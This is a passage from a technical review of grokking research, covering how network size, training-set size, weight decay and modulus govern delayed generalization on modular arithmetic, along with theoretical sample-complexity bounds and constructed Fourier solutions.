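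For p = 113, half of the division table is 6,328 pairs. Storing their answers separately takes 6,328 × 6.85 ≈ 43,300 bits, which at 0.785 bits per parameter requires about 55,200 parameters, or a width of about 38. Song and Ye found that many networks above this size generalized without delay rather than grokking, although they had room to memorize the answers first. The smallest networks that learned the whole table were slightly below the estimated size, so they got the answers right without enough room to store them separately.

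### Memorization time and generalization time

Having room to memorize is different from memorizing quickly. Song and Ye define the memorization time, T_mem, as the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on a random-label dataset with as many examples as the division training set. The generalization time, T_gen, is the number of epochs until the network reaches 99% validation accuracy on division itself. For ten prime moduli from 97 to 139, they fitted

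T_mem ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5f)

T_gen ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.45) · P^(−1.11)

where P is the number of parameters and f is the share of the network's capacity that the labels would fill. For p = 113, f is about 55,200/P.

The memorization time T_mem and the generalization time both fall as the network grows, but among small networks T_mem falls much faster. A network of width 52 has about 98,700 parameters, 1.8 times as many as it needs to store the labels for p = 113. Two such networks still failed to fit the random labels in 30,000 epochs, whereas the fitted law gives a generalization time of about 270 epochs. A network of this size should therefore learn the rule long before it could memorize the training set. The fitted curves for p = 113 cross at roughly 240,000 parameters, where each process takes about 100 epochs, and in larger networks memorization is faster. Song and Ye hypothesize that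 grokking begins near this crossing.

### Where the delay begins

Song and Ye define the onset as the smallest network that shows a delay of at least one epoch in all ten seeds. Across the ten moduli, the measured crossings and the onsets had a rank correlation of 0.988. That alone is weak evidence, because both sizes grow with the modulus. The crossing also predicted the onsets better than the modulus alone or the capacity estimate alone, which is stronger evidence. The test is still not an independent forecast, because they measured both T_gen and the delay from the same validation curves.

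The onset was typically about 32% below the crossing. Song and Ye do not explain this offset, but their definition of a delay may be part of the reason. At p = 113 and width 64, every seed had a delay of at least three epochs. Two networks of the same width needed about 800 epochs on average to fit random labels, several times the generalization time. At that speed, a network could hardly have memorized the division answers before generalizing. Such a short delay may just be the small lead that training accuracy usually has over test accuracy.

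Even the clearer delays are short by the standards of other experiments. In one run at width 128 (about 554,000 parameters), training accuracy reached 99% at about epoch 55 and validation accuracy at about epoch 95. Each epoch had 13 steps, so the delay was about 520 steps. This run would count as comprehension under the 1,000-step rule of Liu and colleagues.

The offset also changes with the training settings. With a weight decay of 0.01, the onset was typically 78% below the crossing. Song and Ye could locate both the onset and the crossing in only 19 of 42 combinations of modulus and weight decay, and in 2 of 25 combinations of modulus and depth. Anyone using the crossing to predict an onset would have to recalibrate for each set-up. It is still unclear whether the crossing can predict the onset in deeper networks.

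### The modulus at which the delay ends

The number of training labels grows roughly as p², so memorization slows as the modulus p increases, while generalization takes slightly fewer epochs. At some modulus, memorization should become slower than generalization in networks of every size.

To find that modulus, Song and Ye set the two laws equal. With x = 15.5f, the condition becomes

x − 1.11 ln x = R(p)

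where R(p) collects the remaining terms and falls as p grows. The left side has a minimum at x = 1.11. Once R(p) drops below that minimum, the equation has no solution and the curves never cross. This happens at p ≈ 168, with a 95% interval of 149 to 193. Beyond it, the theory predicts that no network size groks consistently.

The prediction extrapolates in network size as well as in modulus. The last crossing is at about 1.8 million parameters, where the labels fill 7% of the network's capacity. The fit for T_mem used cases where they would fill at least 22%.

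Song and Ye then tested larger moduli with ten seeds per network size. Five networks beyond the predicted boundary of p = 168 still had a delay in every seed: three sizes at p = 173, one at 181 and one at 191. None did at 193, 197 or 199. This result depends on requiring a delay in all ten seeds. At p = 197 and width 316, eight of the ten had one, though it lasted only one or two epochs. When Song and Ye measured the two times directly, with five seeds, the curves also crossed at all six moduli they tried from 173 to 197, where the fitted laws predict no crossing. The delay fades as the modulus grows, but it does not end sharply at 168.

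The delay before generalization disappears at this boundary, but networks still generalize. In the main sweep at p = 197, with 19,306 training pairs, 177 of 180 runs generalized, most of them without delay. The boundary therefore concerns the upper limit of grokking, not the smallest training set from which a network can learn the rule.

Smaller training sets brought the delay back at the same modulus:

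| Training fraction at p = 197 (pairs) | Network size at which the delay begins |
|---|---|
| 25% (9,653) | about 107,000 parameters |
| 30% (11,583) | about 214,000 parameters |
| 40% (15,444) | about 760,000 parameters |
| 50% (19,306) | no tested size with a delay in all ten seeds |

The table also shows that a larger network needs more training examples before the delay between memorization and generalization disappears. It memorizes the examples so quickly that it has to learn the rule very early to generalize without a delay.

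### Size as a substitute for training time

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) ran the first experiment that treated network size like training time, in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*. They trained transformers of many widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps, with a weight decay of only 0.00001. As width increased, training accuracy rose first, and test accuracy rose only at larger widths. They called this "model-wise grokking" and proposed that a network's size and its training time play equivalent roles. In their account, a network learns several patterns at different speeds, and a pattern that generalizes well but develops slowly can appear late in training or only in a large network.

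Later measurements support this only for small networks. Song and Ye's T_gen falls with network size, so after a fixed number of steps a larger network may have generalized while a smaller one has not. However, this gain seems to fade soon as size increases. Song and Ye did one run at each of four widths from 64 to 512, and the time to generalize fell only as about the −0.12 power of the width. This is closer to the weak width exponent of −0.27 in Kataria's law.

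The trend can reverse at much larger sizes. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) trained transformers with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters on small tables for ten digits. When both inputs used the same numbering of the digits, the median time to generalize rose with model size, from 700 to 900 to 2,300 epochs. When the two inputs used conflicting numberings, the larger networks usually failed to generalize within 15,000 epochs. Lowering the learning rate and raising the limit to 45,000 epochs barely helped the largest network on these tables.

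### Less data for larger networks

Huang and colleagues varied both network size and training-set size on addition modulo 113. Their one-layer transformers had widths from 32 to 64 and trained on 2,000 to 4,000 examples (16% to 31% of the addition table). The widest needed about 3,000 examples for near-perfect validation accuracy, and the narrowest about 4,000. Huang and colleagues concluded that the critical training-set size falls as networks grow.

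They combined this finding with a second one, that larger networks can store more random labels, to draw a map with four zones:

- In "progression", the network is too small to store its training set. It memorizes part of the set, then learns some of the rule, which raises both accuracies.
- In the zone they call "ungrokking", the network can store everything and the training set is below the critical size, so it only memorizes.
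- Near the critical size they place semi-grokking.
- Above it, if the network can still store its training set, they place grokking.

The map predicts that enlarging a network can make it worse before further enlargement makes it better. With 2,600 examples (20%), validation accuracy first rose with width, then fell to zero between widths 24 and 40, and rose again in wider networks. This pattern is called double descent because test error falls twice. With 3,000 examples (23%), accuracy only dipped, and with 4,000 or 5,000 (31% or 39%), the dip disappeared. For the harder formula (a + b)², accuracy still fell to zero with 3,000 examples.

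The experiment gives good evidence that very narrow networks are at a disadvantage. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) is consistent with this. In its experiments with MLPs on modular arithmetic, networks with hidden widths up to 128 fell short of near-perfect accuracy, while those with widths of 192 or more exceeded 99% in all three seeds.

It is less clear whether the narrow networks needed more data or only more time. By a rough parameter count, a one-layer transformer of width 64 is about 3.3 times as large as one of width 32. If Song and Ye's law for T_gen carries over, the narrow network takes about 3.7 times as long to generalize. To generalize in the same number of steps as the wide one, it would need 400 to 500 more examples at the S5 rate, or about 2,700 more under Kataria's law. The observed difference of 1,000 is between these estimates, so speed alone could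 explain it. Varma and colleagues' run with 1,532 examples of the same table also shows that 3,000 is not an absolute minimum for small transformers.

Huang and colleagues also trained networks on 3,000 addition examples mixed with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples that had random answers. To learn addition, the networks had to be about 1,570 times as large as networks trained on addition alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that a network needs spare capacity to learn addition after memorizing the random answers. Storage probably does not fully explain the result. At 0.785 bits per parameter, even 9,000 separate answers would fit into about 78,000 parameters, and the amount of random data hardly changed the size at which addition emerged. The random answers might instead keep pushing the network strongly toward memorization throughout training.

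### More data for larger networks

Zhu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on text. They trained small transformers on up to 21,072 IMDB film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. To slow learning enough to see grokking, they multiplied all starting weights by 10 and used a weight decay of 0.01. In one run, test accuracy stayed near chance (50%) for about 350,000 steps and then jumped to about 87%.

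Accuracy rose gradually with the amount of data, from about 67% with few reviews to about 80% with more. On Yelp, a larger set of reviews, cutting the training data to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. Text classification has no exact rule like the one that fills in an operation table, so a critical size on these tasks depends heavily on the accuracy one requires.

Zhu and colleagues then varied the width from 16 to 256 on IMDB. Wider networks needed a larger share of the reviews to pass 80% accuracy, and networks with more layers showed the same trend. Zhu and colleagues concluded that larger models need more data, but they described their set-up as simplistic and weakly regularized, and suggested this might be why larger models did worse.

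Ootani's results make that explanation more plausible. With a weight decay of 0.01, the number of runs that generalized within 15,000 epochs fell from 10 of 12 at 12,000 parameters to 8 of 12 at 1 million and 1 of 12 at 50 million. With a decay of 0.1 or 0.3, all 12 runs generalized at every size. The task and training data were the same throughout, so the larger networks had enough examples and probably needed more time or stronger decay. The same could be true of the wide networks on IMDB, but nobody has repeated that experiment with stronger decay and longer training.

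*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) also found a difference in timing, in models trained on text. A model with 35 million parameters reached 80% validation accuracy on most grammar datasets earlier in training than one with 130 million, though both showed delayed generalization. This result doesn't show that the larger model required a larger training set.

### More data, less data or different training times

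Whether a larger network needs more or fewer training examples depends on the protocol. Among very small networks trained on modular addition with a fixed step limit, larger ones need fewer examples. With large initial weights, weak weight decay and a fixed step limit, a larger network can appear to need more. Larger networks do need more examples to generalize without delay, as Song and Ye's results at p = 197 show.

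For networks well above the minimum size and with adequate weight decay, the best-supported effect of model size is on training time. None of these studies establishes that model size changes the smallest training set from which such a network could eventually learn the rule, or measures how it affects Varma and colleagues' crossover training-set size. Measuring that effect would require taking networks of several widths that already know the rule and retraining them on the same shrinking subsets. If the wider networks kept the rule with fewer examples, Huang and colleagues' claim would hold for more than speed. The same question arises for sparse parity, where width and data can partly replace each other.

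A larger network cannot make up for information that the training set lacks. Ootani tested this on addition modulo 10, using a training set of 70 of the 100 pairs that left out every pair beginning with certain numbers. With one, two or three numbers left out in this way, no method could expect to exceed 71%, 43% or 14% accuracy, respectively, on the test pairs. Across 144 runs, including some with no number left out, no network significantly exceeded its limit, even with 50 million parameters.

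## A toy theory of when the data fix the rule

If a network is simple enough, we can calculate exactly how much of a table determines the rest. Liu and colleagues did this for the toy model of ordinary addition that they used for their phase diagrams. The model's decoder, the part that outputs the answer, receives only the total of the two numbers' embeddings, E_i + E_j, so two pairs whose embeddings have the same total always get the same answer.

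### Equal sums and the null space

Suppose the training set contains two pairs, (i, j) and (m, n), with the same sum. Liu and colleagues assume an ideal decoder, which fits every training pair and never gives two different totals the same answer. Such a decoder can answer both pairs correctly only if

E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n

Equations like E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈ make generalization possible. If this one holds and the network has learned that 6 + 8 is 14, it also gets 5 + 9 right.

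A training set yields a system of such equations with p unknowns, one for each number. (If the embeddings have several coordinates, each coordinate obeys the same system.) The null space is the set of all arrangements of the embeddings that satisfy every equation, and its dimension, n₀, is the number of independent ways to change the arrangement while still satisfying them all. Evenly spaced points on a line, E_k = a + kb, satisfy the system for any a and b, so n₀ is at least 2. If n₀ is exactly 2, the embeddings must lie on a line in numerical order, evenly spaced. If n₀ is 3 or more, other arrangements fit the training data equally well. With no equations n₀ is p, and each independent equation lowers it by one, so it takes p − 2 independent equations to force the embeddings onto the line.

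### A worked example

Addition of the numbers 0 to 3 has ten unordered pairs. Take (0,2), (1,1), (1,3) and (2,2) as the training set. The first two pairs sum to 2 and the others to 4, which gives

E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁

E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂

The first equation puts 1 halfway between 0 and 2, and the second puts 2 halfway between 1 and 3. Four unknowns and two equations leave n₀ = 2, so these four pairs fix the line. Without (2,2), no other training pair has the same sum as (1,3), so the second equation disappears, n₀ rises to 3, and E₃ can take any value, even though 3 still appears in the training set.

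Even when trained on all four pairs, the network gets none of the other six right. The line implies that 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 have the same answer, but the training set contains only the answers 2 and 4, so the network cannot learn which output stands for 3. The remaining pairs, with sums of 0, 1, 5 and 6, have the same problem.

Covering every number and every answer is a separate condition, and it does not fix the line either. The seven pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (0,3), (2,2), (2,3) and (3,3) contain all four numbers and all seven possible sums. No two of them share a sum, so these pairs yield no equations even though they make up 70% of the table. Covering everything and also fixing the line takes at least nine of the ten pairs, one for each of the seven sums and two more for the equations.

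Coverage matters much less for the modular tables used in the training sweeps. In a random 20% of the addition table modulo 97 (1,882 pairs), each answer appears about 19 times and each number appears in about 39 pairs.

### The 40% threshold

The numbers 0 to 9 form 55 unordered pairs, and fixing the line takes eight independent equations. Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random training set of a given size provides these equations. This probability rises steeply around a training fraction of 40%, or 22 pairs. They then trained networks for up to 10,000 steps and recorded when the embeddings satisfied 95% of the equations that hold on a perfect line. The change from failure to success also came at around 40% in these experiments.

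A simple count gives nearly the same figure. Each training pair adds an equation unless it is the first with its sum. A random set of 22 pairs contains about 13.7 different sums on average, which leaves about 8.3 equations, just above the eight required. Some of these equations may be redundant, so a particular set may need a few more pairs. A deliberately chosen set can be much smaller. The ten pairs that sum to 9 or 10, only 18% of the table, are enough to fix the line.

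The 40% threshold applies to the arrangement of the embeddings, not to test accuracy. Liu and colleagues write that a unique line would give perfect generalization, but every sum in the test set must also occur in training. With 22 random training pairs, about a third of the test pairs have a sum that never occurs in training, so even a perfect line would give an average test accuracy of about 68%. Liu and colleagues include this requirement in their formula for predicted accuracy, which agreed well with the measured accuracy.

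For the permutation group S3, the threshold was near 50% (18 of 36 products), based on the best run at each training fraction. The threshold may be higher because deducing a new equation takes three known equations instead of two when order matters. Measured accuracy on S3 was sometimes above the prediction, so those networks must also generalize in some way the theory leaves out.

### How fast the line forms

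To predict training time, Liu and colleagues replace the real loss with an effective loss that depends only on the embeddings:

ℓ_eff = (1/Z₀) · average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|²

The average is over all the equations the training set yields, and Z₀ is the sum of the squared lengths of the embeddings. Because the loss is divided by Z₀, shrinking all the embeddings towards zero does not lower it.

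The theory assumes that the embeddings move downhill on this loss. Their motion splits into p independent patterns, each proportional to e^(−λt), where the rates λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The two smallest eigenvalues are always zero, because shifting or stretching the line does not change the loss. The third smallest, λ₃, is the rate at which the slowest deviation from the line fades. It is zero exactly when n₀ is 3 or more, and the line then never forms. Otherwise the line forms in a time proportional to 1/λ₃, or about 1/(λ₃η) steps at a learning rate of η.

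In the example with four numbers and Z₀ = 1, the four training pairs give λ₃ = 2. Adding (0,3) and (1,2) gives a third equation, E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂. This equation follows from the first two, so it adds no information about the arrangement, but it raises λ₃ to 4 and halves the predicted time. So in this theory, data beyond the minimum still speed up learning.

The training sweeps left open whether longer training would eventually produce generalization in every case. In the theory, a model trained on a set with λ₃ = 0 never generalizes, however high the step limit, while other sets lead to generalization in finite time. Only the probability of drawing a set with λ₃ = 0 changes gradually with the training fraction.

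Networks whose training sets had a larger λ₃ formed the line sooner, as predicted, but the measured times did not closely match the predicted ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to the gap between the effective loss and the real one. The constant in the formula is also only approximate. The derivation gives 1/(λ₃η) steps, but the line in their comparison plot is half that. When trajectories were compared directly, both the theoretical and the trained embeddings took about 3/(λ₃η) steps to settle, by which time the slowest deviation should have shrunk to about 5% of its initial size.

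### Real decoders

Trained networks usually satisfied fewer equations than their data implied. Liu and colleagues trained networks on six of the ten pairs in the four-number task, enough to determine the line, but the networks still learned various incomplete arrangements. The arrangements were better when the decoder learned more slowly. The theoretical threshold is the point at which the data determine the line, and a real network may need more data or better settings to find it.

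Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, show how a decoder can prevent the structure from forming. They consider two embeddings that ought to coincide, separated by a distance 2r, and a decoder that is approximately linear between them, with slope A. In one dimension, training changes both:

dr/dt = −η_x · A²r

dA/dt = −2η_A · Ar²

Here η_x and η_A are the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder. The quantity A²/(2η_A) − r²/η_x stays constant during training. If it is positive, r shrinks to zero and the embeddings merge. If it is negative, the slope reaches zero first, and the decoder maps both points to the same output while they are still apart, which an ideal decoder would never do. The same training data can therefore produce either outcome, depending on the learning rates and starting values. The effective loss corresponds to the limit in which the decoder hardly changes.

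The toy model also has addition built in, which an ordinary network has to learn. Baek and colleagues measured how much extra data networks need when they lack such knowledge, using yes-or-no relations among 30 items, such as which of two items comes first. Specifying one of the 30! possible orderings takes about 108 bits. Each example supplies at most one bit, so a learner needs at least 108 of the 900 ordered pairs (12%). Real networks needed more, and the paper calls the part of the excess that depends on the architecture the inductive gap. This gap was smallest when the decoder received the difference between the two embeddings and had no hidden layers, a design that suits ordering.

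By the same count, a learner that knew a table was addition modulo 97, but not which name stood for which number, would need at least 76 or so examples, since each supplies at most 6.6 bits. Varma and colleagues' transformers needed about 1,500 examples for the somewhat larger table modulo 113, so matching names to numbers accounts for only a small part of the data that networks use.

### Sums that wrap around

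The theory does not carry over directly to modular addition. If all pairs with the same sum modulo p had equal embedding totals, the step from each number's embedding to the next would be the same, including the step from p − 1 back to 0. These p equal steps would lead back to the starting embedding, so each step would be zero. All the embeddings would then coincide, and even an ideal decoder could not tell the sums apart.

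In practice, the embeddings form a circle. The totals of all pairs with the same sum then lie on one line through the centre, but at different distances from the centre, so the decoder has to give the same answer at every distance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their equations do not cover such a decoder, which divides the plane into "pizza slices". They also say that their 40% figure agrees with the results of Power and colleagues, but those results come from other tables and other networks. Networks trained on modular arithmetic have since generalized from as little as 12% of the table.

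Their broader idea, that generalization depends on finding the right arrangement, has more support. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used the symmetry of a group's table to calculate in advance which low-dimensional subspace the embeddings should occupy. For modular addition, the calculation gives the waves of the Fourier solution. For S5, which has 120 permutations, the smallest suitable subspace has 16 of the 120 dimensions. Networks trained on 40% of the S5 table (5,760 products) took a median of 64,050 steps to generalize, but only 150 when Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to this subspace. The training data were therefore sufficient, and the unconfined networks spent nearly all of their training time finding the arrangement. The delay varied by tens of thousands of steps between random training sets of the same size, though the networks ended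 in the same subspace. In the toy theory, too, λ₃ depends on which pairs are in the training set as well as on how many.

Varma and colleagues object that the theory covers only non-modular addition with an inexpressive architecture and does not explain semi-grokking. The second objection is somewhat too broad, since the theory allows middling accuracy when the data fix only part of the arrangement or leave out some answers. But one of their networks stalled at middling accuracy and later got every test pair right from the same 1,532 examples, so a lack of information probably did not cause the stall. The theory also cannot explain ungrokking, because it does not include a competing memorizing circuit.

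### Weights that solve modular addition

In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Andrey Gromov wrote down explicit weights for a network that adds modulo p. It has one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs. For the numbers n and m, neuron k computes

[cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkm/p + φ₂)]²

where φ₁ and φ₂ are phases, which shift the waves sideways and differ from neuron to neuron. Expanding the square produces, among other terms, a wave that depends on n + m. The output layer multiplies the result by cos(2πkq/p + φ₃) for each candidate answer q, which produces a term

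cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

Gromov sets φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, so the phases cancel in this term and its waves add up across all the neurons when q is the right answer. Every other term keeps a random phase, so those terms largely cancel if the network is wide enough. Gromov also trained networks by plain gradient descent, without weight decay, and they learned waves whose phases approximately obey the same condition. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the constructed network, because training can adjust the phases instead of leaving them random.

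Gromov had no such formula for multiplication. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* supplied one, along with another for sums of many terms, and combined the resulting networks as "experts" that can generalize on arbitrary modular polynomials, including some that trained networks had failed to learn. A solution can therefore exist even when ordinary training on nearly the whole table does not find it.

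### A critical fraction for each operation

Gromov uses α_c for the smallest training fraction that permits grokking and suggests it as a measure of an operation's complexity. For n² + nm + m², the network never reached 100% test accuracy when trained on less than 95% of the table (about 8,900 pairs for p = 97), whereas about half the table was enough for addition. Gromov hoped for a formula for the lowest α_c that any learning method could achieve, but did not have one.

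The measured α_c also depends on the training method. AdamW appeared to need less data than plain gradient descent, but Gromov could not rule out that gradient descent would also succeed with about 20% of the data (1,882 pairs) if trained for an extremely long time, so the measured α_c is the threshold observed in these runs. Gromov expected a guided choice of examples to lower it, as the ten well-chosen pairs do in the toy theory.

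Most tables have no useful critical fraction, because they follow no rule. *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares addition modulo 97 with random Latin squares, tables in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. Gu and colleagues scrambled the rows, columns and answers of the addition table separately and trained on 30% of it (2,823 pairs). All 30 runs generalized, with a median test accuracy of 100%. On the random squares, all 24 runs fitted their training pairs but ended with test accuracy below 0.14%, worse than guessing. Gu and colleagues also prove that for large random Latin squares, no learner can reliably fill in any fixed share of the missing entries from a fixed fraction of the table.

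Some tables have more than one threshold, because one part of the rule can be learned from far less data than the rest. Gu and colleagues built a table with 64 symbols, each combining a coarse class and a fine class. The coarse classes follow a simple group rule, and the fine classes follow a random 8 × 8 Latin square. With about 20% of the table (832 pairs), networks could predict which of two sets of coarse classes the answer belonged to, with a median accuracy of 95%, but they got the full answer right only 1.7% of the time, which is about chance. Full-answer accuracy rose to 88% with 30% of the table (1,216 pairs) and to 98.5% with 41% (1,664 pairs).

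Gromov also found that α_c falls as the modulus grows, and Gu and colleagues found the same trend for addition. The smallest training fraction at which all five seeds reached 100% test accuracy within 80,000 updates fell from 33% at modulus 47 to 20% at modulus 211. The number of training pairs still rose, from 728 to 8,904.

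## Sample requirements as the modulus grows

As the modulus p grew in Gu and colleagues' experiments on addition, the threshold rose as a number of pairs but fell as a fraction of the table. This is possible because the size of the table grows as p^2. If the number of examples a network needs grows as p^a, the fraction it needs changes as p^(a−2), so the number rises and the fraction falls for any a between 0 and 2.

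An exponent below 2 is plausible because a network has to arrange only p numbers, even though the table has p² entries. Whether it can take advantage of this depends on how it learns, and proofs for different kinds of learner give requirements from about p examples to a fixed share of all p² pairs.

### Kernel methods need a fixed share of the table

The kernel regime, in which the network's features stay as they were at the start, requires the most training data. Mohamadi and colleagues derive this requirement from symmetry. If the starting weights are independent random draws, they have the same distribution for every symbol, and gradient descent and Adam both preserve this symmetry. On average, the network therefore makes the same error on the real table as on one where the names of the first numbers, the second numbers and the answers are each randomly scrambled in a different way.

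A kernel method fixes its measure of similarity before training. With n training pairs and p candidate answers, everything it can output is a weighted sum of np fixed patterns. A full table of scores has p³ entries, one for each pair and candidate answer, and the scrambled tables spread almost evenly over all the directions in that space. On average, np fixed patterns can capture only about np/p³ = n/p² of a scrambled table. The exact bound is

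share of squared error left ≥ 1 − 1/p − (n/p²) · e^(2/(p−1))

The squared error compares each score with 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and the share is relative to the error of a predictor that always outputs zero. The bound holds even for the best possible weights in the sum.

A kernel method trained on 30% of the table modulo 97 (2,823 pairs) leaves at least 68% of the error. It can therefore hardly improve on a lookup table that stores those answers and scores all candidates equally on the other pairs, which would leave 69%. Halving the error takes at least 48% of the table, or about 4,500 pairs. The required fraction hardly changes with the modulus p, so the number of pairs needed grows as p².

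A network in the kernel regime can still fit its training set. Mohamadi and colleagues prove this for a variant of the task in which the network receives a, b and a candidate answer c, and outputs a single number indicating whether c is right. The width it needs grows only as the number of training examples divided by p, apart from a logarithmic factor. One would therefore expect a network in this phase of training to reach perfect training accuracy but generalize poorly.

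Mohamadi and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the proof, since a large squared error does not imply wrong answers. A predictor that gave every right answer a score of 0.01 and every other answer 0 would have perfect accuracy but 98% of the all-zero predictor's error. They suspect that a similar bound holds for accuracy, but have not proved one. There is some reason to expect poor accuracy as well as large error in very wide networks, because the similarity between two pairs there depends only on the numbers they share. Leaving mirror images aside, the training pairs most similar to 12 + 30 are those that start with 12 or end with 30, and none of them has the answer 42.

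### Large margins and p^(5/3) examples

Networks that have left the kernel regime can need far fewer examples. The second main theorem of Mohamadi and colleagues covers two-layer networks whose hidden neurons square their inputs, as in Gromov's construction. It concerns the margin, the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the highest other score. In these networks, doubling every weight multiplies every score by eight, so the theorem divides the smallest margin on the training set by the cube of the largest weight. If this ratio is at least of order p and the network fits its training set, then

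test error ≤ about √(p^(5/3)/n)

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. The error becomes small once n is well above p^(5/3).

The exponent 5/3 comes from an argument about noise in the weights. Each hidden neuron has 3p weights, so a network whose width is proportional to p has on the order of p² weights. Counting weights alone suggests that the network needs on the order of p² examples, no better than a kernel method. But a network with a large margin still gets its training pairs right with fairly strong random noise added to every weight. Its weights therefore need little precision and can store less about individual examples, which lowers the requirement from p² to p^(5/3).

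The width h must be at least 8p, or 776 neurons for p = 97, because Mohamadi and colleagues show that a large enough margin is possible by constructing a version of the Fourier solution with that many neurons. The width must also stay below a fixed multiple of p, because extra neurons don't raise the attainable margin enough to offset the extra weights. By their general formula, the number of training samples required is about p · h^(2/3), which reaches p², the whole table, when h = p^(3/2).

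The theorem assumes the large margin and does not prove that training produces it. Mohamadi and colleagues write that gradient descent will eventually find a generalizing solution if it has enough data, but the results they rely on are weaker. Gradient descent on cross-entropy tends to raise the margin relative to the ordinary weight norm, not relative to the largest weight. AdamW does limit the largest weight, but it may settle on a solution that is not the best one within that limit. When they trained on 2p^(5/3) pairs with a tiny penalty on the largest weight, that weight did not grow with p, which is consistent with the assumption but does not prove it.

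The exponent 5/3 also depends on the network, not only on modular addition. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, prove that any two-layer network of width d that fits its training set generalizes from about d · p examples, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem makes no assumption about margins and covers most common kinds of neuron. If the width is proportional to p, the theorem again gives p². But two neurons that compute sines are enough to add exactly, because they already produce the waves that other networks have to learn. A network of this kind therefore needs only about p examples.

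Huang and Li also show that learners that treat all answer names alike need at least order p examples, because they cannot tell apart answers they have never seen. At p = 97, for example, about 37% of the answers have still not appeared after 97 random pairs.

### Stable features from M log M examples

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* approaches the question through the features that single neurons learn. Tian, its author, writes the modulus as M and studies two-layer networks trained on squared error. At first, only the output layer learns, and it fits the training set using the random features of the hidden layer. Weight decay leaves a small error in the fit, and this error sends a signal back to the hidden layer. Under that signal, each neuron changes its weights w independently so as to increase an energy function:

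E(w) = ½ · sum over answers c of [sum of (r − r̄) over training pairs with answer c]²

Here r is the neuron's response to a pair and r̄ is its average response over the training set. The energy is high if pairs with the same answer tend to move the response in the same direction, so a neuron with high energy carries information about the answer.

Every local maximum of this function is a single wave from the Fourier solution if M is odd, the neurons square their inputs, and the training set contains the whole table. In an idealized version with complex-valued weights, 2M − 2 such neurons can reproduce the whole table. For M = 97, that is 192 neurons, compared with 9,409 if each pair were stored in its own neuron.

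Training on only part of the table changes the shape of the energy function, and its maxima may move or vanish. Tian proves that about M log M random pairs are enough to keep the wave-like maxima with high probability. Keeping them with many fewer would be hard, because it takes about that many random pairs to cover all the numbers. At M = 97, M ln M is about 444, and after that many random pairs one number is on average still missing from the first position.

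For groups in which the order of multiplication matters, the theorem multiplies the requirement by d², where d is the dimension of the feature. The 16-dimensional subspace that Jeong and colleagues found for S5 corresponds to d = 4. Without its unknown constant, the formula gives about 9,200 of the 14,400 products, more than twice the 3,600 to 4,320 from which Power and colleagues' networks generalized. The formula describes how the requirement grows but cannot predict the threshold for a particular table.

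Training also may not end at a surviving generalizing maximum, because the energy function can have memorizing maxima at the same time, and these may be higher. At M = 127, Tian trained networks on 3,225 pairs, more than five times M ln M, but they still memorized at the largest learning rate, and the memorizing solution had the higher energy. In runs at M = 23, 71 and 127 with 15 seeds, networks near the threshold generalized more often with smaller learning rates. According to Tian, small steps keep the weights within the region that leads to a wave, while large steps can carry them out.

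Tian expects that, when data are scarce, very long training will move the weights to the higher, memorizing maxima of the energy function. However, Varma and colleagues' run with 1,532 examples modulo 113 switched from memorizing to generalizing after about 18 million steps. The energy function describes neurons only while they learn independently, so it may not cover such late changes. The theory also does not predict how long each stage of training lasts.

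### The formulas and the measured thresholds

The table shows what the formulas give for two moduli if one leaves out all constants and, for p^(5/3), the logarithmic factors as well.

| Growth of the requirement | p = 97 | p = 997 |
|---|---|---|
| p² (whole table) | 9,409 (100%) | 994,009 (100%) |
| p^(5/3) | 2,048 (22%) | 99,500 (10%) |
| p ln p | 444 (4.7%) | 6,884 (0.7%) |

The two fractions fall at very different rates, so measurements over a wide range of moduli should distinguish them. The number of pairs at Gu and colleagues' threshold rose by a factor of 12.2 between moduli 47 and 211. Over the same range, p^(5/3) also grows by a factor of 12.2, p ln p by 6.2 and p² by 20. The match with p^(5/3) is close, but it is based on two endpoints with five seeds each and a limit of 80,000 updates.

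Mohamadi and colleagues report that their sweep with two-layer networks supports p^(5/3). Tian reports an equally good match with M log M, averaged over 20 seeds, for prime and composite moduli and for products of smaller groups. The sweeps differ in their training methods, since Mohamadi and colleagues used cross-entropy and Tian's theory assumes squared error. Both measured thresholds empirically, so neither scaling necessarily describes how much data a network would need with unlimited training time.

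### Runs at moduli 53 and 401

Nanda and colleagues repeated their modulus-113 experiment with smaller and larger primes.

| Modulus | Weight decay | Training fraction (pairs) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1 | 30% (843) | never generalized |
| 53 | 5 | 30% (843) | grokking |
| 113 | 1 | 20% (2,554) | no generalization in 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 1 | 30–50% (3,831–6,385) | grokking |
| 113 | 1 | 60% (7,661) | immediate generalization |
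| 401 | 1 | 5% and 10% (8,040 and 16,080) | never generalized |
| 401 | 1 | 20% and 30% (32,160 and 48,240) | immediate generalization |

At a weight decay of 1, no single training fraction separates success from failure, since 30% was too little at modulus 53 but enough at 113. A fixed number of examples doesn't separate them either, since 3,831 pairs were enough at 113 but 16,080 were too few at 401. A threshold of 1.2 · p^(5/3), with the constant taken from Gu and colleagues' data, correctly separates all the successes from the failures at that weight decay, and so does 7 · p ln p. These runs therefore rule out a constant fraction for this set-up but do not distinguish between the two growth laws.

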